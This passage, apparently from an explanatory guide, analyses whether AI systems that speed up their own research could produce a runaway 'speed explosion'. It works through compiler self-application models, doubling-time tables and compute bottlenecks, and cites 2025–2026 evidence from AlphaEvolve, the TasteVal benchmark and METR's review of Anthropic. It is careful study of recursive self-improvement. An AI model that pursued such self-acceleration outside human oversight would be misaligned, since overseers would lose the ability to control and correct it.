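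1. *mix*(interpreter, program) = compiled program. Once *mix* has specialized the interpreter to one program, the result needs only that program's data. It does the same as the original program but is written in the interpreter's own language, so *mix* has compiled the program.
2. *mix*(*mix*, interpreter) = compiler. Someone who compiles many programs this way gives *mix* the same interpreter every time. Specializing *mix* to that interpreter produces a compiler, which needs only the program.
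3. *mix*(*mix*, *mix*) = compiler generator. Someone who makes compilers for many languages gives *mix* a copy of itself every time. Specializing *mix* to *mix* produces a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

A group in Copenhagen first achieved this on a computer in 1985, according to Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*.

Each application of *mix* to itself gives something more general than the one before, so it might seem that a fourth would go further still. But suppose we call the compiler generator *G* and give it *mix* as its input. By definition, *G* turns any program *p* into *mix*(*mix*, *p*). Therefore

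*G*(*mix*) = *mix*(*mix*, *mix*) = *G*.

The compiler generator produces an exact copy of itself, and every further round produces another. Robert Glück examined this step in *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* (2009). According to Williams and Perugini, he concluded that repeatedly applying a partial evaluator to itself can yield any compiler generator that reproduces itself this way.

Glück (2012) measured how much time self-application saved in *Bootstrapping Compiler Generators from Partial Evaluators*. One partial evaluator took 171.3 milliseconds to produce its compiler generator by the third of Futamura's methods. The compiler generator then reproduced itself in 33.4 milliseconds, about five times as fast. For a second partial evaluator, the time fell from 406.6 to 62.5 milliseconds. Running either compiler generator again would give the same program in the same time.

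Glück also showed that the process reaches the same end point from a different starting point. He applied an existing compiler generator, which could be handwritten, to a partial evaluator. He then applied the result to the same partial evaluator, and repeated this step once more. After these three rounds, the resulting compiler generator reproduced itself exactly. The second round's product was already as fast as the third's, though up to twice as large.

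The fourth step is more useful when its input is new. In *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection*, Glück used a partial evaluator, Unmix, to turn two other partial evaluators into two new compiler generators. What was new in them came from the people who wrote those two partial evaluators. Without new input, self-application gives a constant-factor speedup and then no more, as we would expect from the limit on linear speedup.

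### Searching until the time runs out

The compiler argument assumes that the compiler finishes its work. Yudkowsky himself describes an exception, in which a compiler has far more possible optimizations to examine than it has time for. After an hour, it stops and uses whatever it has found. If it ran faster, it would find more in the hour, so its second output would be better than its first.

More speed can change what a program is able to do if the program searches against a clock. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared a simple self-improving program with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion. More speed changed the kind of thinking Deep Blue could do, but the self-improving program only reached the same results sooner, because it had used up its small set of methods.

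Yudkowsky didn't expect the exception to help compilers much. Suppose an hour's search at the original speed makes the compiler 20% faster. In its next hour it can do 20% more searching, so if the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, it finds a speedup of 24%. The hour after that gives 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. If *s* is the compiler's speed compared with the original, each round replaces *s* with

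1 + 0.2*s*,

and this settles at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Chalmers describes a similar possibility for intelligence. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the improvements never add up to more than about 22%.

However, Yudkowsky's result depends on his compiler starting its search from scratch every hour, which he doesn't mention. Suppose it instead stores the optimizations it has found and continues from where it stopped. After two hours it has done 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 hours' worth of searching at the original speed. If each hour's worth still adds 20% of the original speed, the compiler is 44% faster than it was originally.

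| Hours of searching | Speed if it starts afresh each hour | Speed if it keeps its results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.248 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 6.19 |

The compiler in the last column grows exponentially, at 20% an hour. The two compilers search equally well, but only one stores its own results, as Soar does through chunking.

Memory wouldn't be enough in practice, because later optimizations are usually harder to find than early ones. Yudkowsky calls the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic. He also discusses EURISKO, the program Lenat wrote after AM. EURISKO stored its heuristics and could apply them to each other. For instance, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and arrived at one to investigate cases close to extremes. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it came to a halt even though Lenat weeded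 out bad heuristics.

### When each doubling takes more work

A simple model shows how much harder later improvements can get before they prevent a runaway. Suppose a system repeatedly doubles its speed, and each doubling requires *f* times as much work as the one before. Because the system works twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes *f*/2 times as long.

If *f* is less than 2, the doublings get shorter, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. With *f* = 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so together they take 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times as long as the first. If *f* is exactly 2, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *f* is 3, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

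| Growth in work per doubling (*f*) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 27 days | 3.8 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | no limit |
| 3 | 18 months | 38 years | 113 years | no limit |

Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule has *f* = 1, since every doubling takes two years of subjective work. Solomonoff's equations also have *f* = 1, because each doubling of *x* takes the same number of scientist-years. Even if each doubling took 50% more work than the last, the process would still run away, but it would take twice as long.

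Improvement can slow down without stopping. In the last row of the table, the system still becomes 1,024 times as fast, though it takes over a century. By contrast, no amount of further work would improve the self-compiling compiler a second time.

The history of computer chips suggests a value for *f*. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as much research as it had in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more research than the last, since 1.15<sup>21</sup> is about 19. If this held for a system that did its own research, *f* would be 1.15, well below 2.

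That is a point in favor of the speed explosion. Returns that diminish at the rate seen in chip research would not prevent a runaway in this model, even though critics often cite diminishing returns as an objection. But chip research is an imperfect comparison. Denser chips are not proportionally faster, and the speed of individual processors has risen much more slowly since the mid-2000s. Chip researchers also ran experiments and built factories, and a faster mind wouldn't necessarily have shortened either.

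### Waiting for the world

According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the same series, the writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thinking can't speed up progress very much, because progress will soon have to wait for slower processes. We can add this to the model. Suppose each doubling needs, besides the work, a fixed wait *w* for data from outside. If the first doubling's work takes time *T*, the *n*th doubling lasts

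*T*(*f*/2)<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *w*.

When *f* is less than 2, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. Each doubling takes at least *w*, so the runaway turns into steady exponential growth. When *f* is 2 or more, growth is even slower.

Suppose *T* is one year, *f* is 1.5 and *w* is one month. Without the wait, the system would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. With it, the first ten take about 4.6 years. The wait removes the mathematical singularity, but this would not reassure people living through the change, because the later doublings still come about once a month and the system's speed grows about 4,000-fold a year.

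A longer wait changes the outcome greatly. If every doubling needs a new kind of chip and each new factory takes three years to build, speed can double at most once every three years, which is slower than chip density doubled in the twentieth century. Once *f* is well below 2, the length of the wait matters much more than the exact value of *f*.

A fast system would have plenty of time to plan around its waits. At 1,024 times its original speed, a month in the laboratory would equal 85 years of thought. The system could choose its experiments carefully, run many at once, and replace some of them with simulations. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope with a slow world partly by being very small or by working in a virtual one. But a simulation can show only what follows from the facts and laws put into it. When the system doesn't know how a new material behaves, it may have to make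 some and measure it.

The wait for data therefore depends on which of Dietterich's two kinds of learning a doubling requires. Symbol-level learning only works out the consequences of what the system already knows, so *w* can be close to zero. If the doubling depends on a fact that no amount of computing would reveal, the system has to learn at the knowledge level, and can do so only as fast as observation or experiment allows. Building a factory causes a similar delay even when the system knows exactly what to build, because it may still have to wait for the concrete to set.

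Improving software can avoid most of these waits, but it may reach a limit. For example, a system that already sorted lists with the fewest possible comparisons could not double its sorting speed again by improving the method. Hardware has more room for improvement, but improving it usually requires experiments and manufacturing. A speed explosion would be most plausible where software is still far from its limits and new ideas can be tested entirely on a computer.

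### What the model leaves out

The model treats speed as a single number that applies equally to all the thinking that improvement requires, but Yudkowsky considers a case where the speedup is uneven. The economist Robin Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and wanted to build tools for making better tools, never took over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make someone 10% better at some problems but wouldn't help with a lot of other work. When Hanson objected that office workers had surely gained more than 10%, Yudkowsky replied that only gains that helped people make better tools would count.

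Even a small share of unassisted work can stop a runaway. Suppose *f* is 1.5, but people have to do a tenth of the work in each doubling at their ordinary speed. If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes under nine months. After that the doublings take longer, because the amount of work left to people grows by half each time. The tenth takes almost four years. A fixed wait in each doubling would slow growth less, because it would still allow steady exponential growth.

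The model also keeps *f* constant, but the factor by which each doubling is harder than the one before may change. A new idea, such as the transistor, can make the next several doublings easier than the last one. Near a theoretical minimum, *f* becomes infinite, since no amount of work will give another doubling.

Physics sets such a minimum for hardware too. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, so a signal can't cross a machine of that size more than about three billion times a second, however fast its parts are. A smaller machine has shorter delays, but it has less room for memory and is harder to cool. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Current AI chips of about that weight perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup>, so no more than about 120 doublings remain. Heat would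 probably end the process long before then, but 30 doublings would be enough for a billionfold speedup.

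## What AI systems that speed up their own development have gained

A speed explosion would need AI systems that speed up the research that produces their successors, and some systems now do this. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 range from one routine that runs faster on the same chip to a company whose models are improving faster. These cases differ in how much the systems needed facts they could not have worked out themselves.

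### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to write and improve programs, is the clearest case of a gain purely in speed. In the system described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each new version, and a database stores the results. An evolutionary algorithm then picks which stored programs to put in the next prompts.

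One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel used to train Gemini itself. A kernel is a small routine that does a great deal of arithmetic, and this one multiplies large grids of numbers by splitting the job into smaller multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the job, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two figures differ so much because the kernel is only a small part of training. Suppose training used to take 100 days. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, so to save one day it must have taken about 5.3 of the 100. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, because speeding up one part of a job can never save more than the time that part took, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for the pieces where a speedup will have the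 most impact, so speeding up most other routines would presumably have saved less.

The faster kernel computes the same products as the old one, apart perhaps from rounding, so Gemini learns what it would have learned anyway. For Gemini, this is strictly symbol-level learning. The search for the kernel is a slightly less pure case, because a routine's running time depends on the chip as well as the code. A system with the chip's full design could in principle calculate that time, but a system that times the routine as it runs is taking a measurement from the world.

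Finishing training 1% sooner does little to speed up the next improvement. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% reductions, and further work on this kernel could provide at most four more. Google DeepMind also reported that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. For a laboratory with many kernels to optimize, that faster process may well be worth more than the 1% cut in training time.

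AlphaEvolve has had larger successes of the same kind, but they contribute less directly to its own development. It sped up one version of FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, by up to 32.5%. A Google Cloud promotional page credits it with doubling the speed at which the payments company Klarna trains its models. AlphaEvolve doesn't run on Klarna's models, so that speedup doesn't improve AlphaEvolve. It also found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. That result follows from algebra alone and doesn't depend on timing measurements.

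### Choosing which experiments to run

AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs because each is quick to score. Training even a small language model takes hours, so a researcher has to choose experiments carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose such experiments.

Two agents divide the work. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

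Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret, but they published another task that they had not used. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million on which to train a small language model. Its score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages. In their sample first experiment, each language gets an equal share of about 55 million tokens. The pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model trains on the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher can use the score and later experiments to find out whether it would be better to give some of Zulu's share to Turkish.

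Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same Coder and limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

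The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, and ignoring chip time, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The time a model takes to reach a given score has fallen at an accelerating rate, so this too looks like a gain in speed.

It did not come from new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 submissions with the published literature, and it found no wholly new component in any of them. The human experts' submissions had none either. The strongest experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from luck. They first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment.

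The tasks are also easier than most research because they have a quick, reliable score and need only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

### Whether a computer experiment adds knowledge

When a system runs an experiment on a computer, it learns a fact that it could in principle have calculated, because the run is itself a calculation. The training script, the documents and the random starting values determine the trained model's score, so a system that has all of these and unlimited time can get the score by carrying out the steps. By Dietterich's test, the experiment is therefore symbol-level learning for the system as a whole, although the score comes from outside if we treat the Researcher alone as the system.

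An experiment on Zulu text reveals something about Zulu, but it extracts that information from documents the system already had. AQ11 could likewise have extracted its rules for soybean diseases after being cut off from the world, using only the descriptions of plants it had been given.

Chance complicates this only slightly. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, the scores varied. Dietterich would count real randomness in the hardware as an input. But a researcher wants to know how well a method does on average, and the system could calculate that too.

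Small experiments that guide large decisions are harder to classify. A way of choosing documents may help a model with 33 million parameters but do nothing for one thousands of times larger, so adopting it for the larger model because it worked in the small experiment is an inductive leap. Yet the laboratory could have trained the larger model both ways and compared the results. The leap avoids that computation, as LEX's guesses about operators avoided a search, so by the test of unlimited time the leap also adds only speed.

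The classification holds for only some of the activities that the word "experiment" covers. In *TasteVal* the Researcher can also use the internet, and a paper it finds there may contain facts that it could not calculate from its own data. A company also gains such facts when it finds out which of two answers its customers prefer, as does a chemist who measures the strength of a new material.

Prediction offers a practical way to tell the cases apart. A Researcher that could predict an experiment's result would not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. They measured errors as a fraction of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The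 best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. With enough skill and computing, a model could close all of it, because the answer is implicit in what it already has. But even a highly skilled model could not predict customers' preferences if its data contained no information about them.

These experiments take time even though they count as symbol-level learning. A system that only has to work out consequences must still wait for the chip that trains the test model, which doesn't speed up when the Researcher does. This limits how fast the system's doublings can come. In *TasteVal*, an attempt that uses both of its limits in full takes 120 hours. If everything except the chip became infinitely fast, the attempt would still take 40 hours, a threefold speedup. To do better, the Researcher has to need fewer experiments. At Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3, the 40 hours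 would shrink to about 17.

### The pace at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Whole laboratories combine all these kinds of gain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

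The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors'.

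METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

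In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that figures in the private version of the document implied 1.97 on one leading indicator. Separately, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

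These figures don't distinguish gains in speed from gains in knowledge. The index rises by the same amount whether a model improved because engineers wrote code faster, because they chose better experiments, or because the company bought new data from human experts. The public evidence shows only that the improvements came sooner.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's account adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model scored above the index's trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater organizational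 investment.

Then, in an interview published on 29 November, one of the laboratory's leaders called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The remark may have referred to later work, but both statements can be true of the same period. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to keep up its pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort and so be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating.

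### How far experiments hold back faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because better methods get more out of the same computing. Only the second depends directly on research. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now advance three times as fast for the total to double. If they used to supply two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a range of two to three.
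2. To find better methods, researchers need computing for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally and the computing has not grown any faster than before, progress rises with the square root of labour. A speedup of two to three then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

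Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold. Cotra says a tenfold speedup is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day outside than like each researcher becoming a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

Code output gives another rough check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argued that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though colleagues disagreed. If half of a researcher's time used to go to work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work is not such a strict bottleneck. One reply to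 Kwa was that a team might use the faster coding to test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

Cotra's second step is the one that matters most for the future, and it assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, doubts this. Engineers who write and debug code several times faster still need time on a cluster, electricity and clean data to find out whether an idea works, so the pressure shifts to the hardware. Economists describe such cases with a formula in which *L* is labour, *C* is computing, and a number ρ expresses how easily one replaces the other:

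progress = (½*C*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cotra's square root. The further ρ falls below zero, the more a shortage of one input slows research. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew and *C* stayed at 1.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
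| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first three rows differ by less than a factor of 1.5 with ten times the labour, but with unlimited labour one has no limit and another stops at four. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how severe the bottleneck will be later. If Cotra is right that better methods now arrive more than twice as fast, that would rule out only the last row.

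In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate ρ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour readily replaced computing. In another, which accounted for the experiments worth running getting larger as the most advanced models grew, neither was much use without the other. Data on four companies over ten years are not enough to choose between the two versions.

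Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how laboratories use computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments. The company probably wouldn't pay for this if thinking were a good substitute, which supports those who are pessimistic about how much AI can speed up its own development. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought argued in 2025, however, that the same hardware can support more experiments as methods become more efficient, and that clever researchers can learn more from small experiments.

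*TasteVal* gives Davidson's side some direct support, since a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as running the experiments on a chip 2.3 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. The chip time it needed to reach the same score then fell by a factor of about 1.4, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The whole attempt cost 53% more.

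They applied their trend to two forecasting models, assuming it also holds in large laboratories. One model, from the AI Futures Project, gives a probability that better choice of experiments would by itself make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Their figures raised that probability from 51% to 88%. This assumes that AI models will get better at choosing problems as fast as they have at designing experiments, which nobody has measured.

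The other model comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI could keep speeding up progress in methods on its own. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to increase effective research effort by about 17%. From speedups that companies had reported, they estimated an increase of only about 9%, but they left out any improvement in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this improvement raises the effective amount of computing for experiments by about 16% per point. After adding it to the model, they concluded that progress could sustain itself across most of the range Cunningham's group considered plausible for the returns to better researchers, provided that AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could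 sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.
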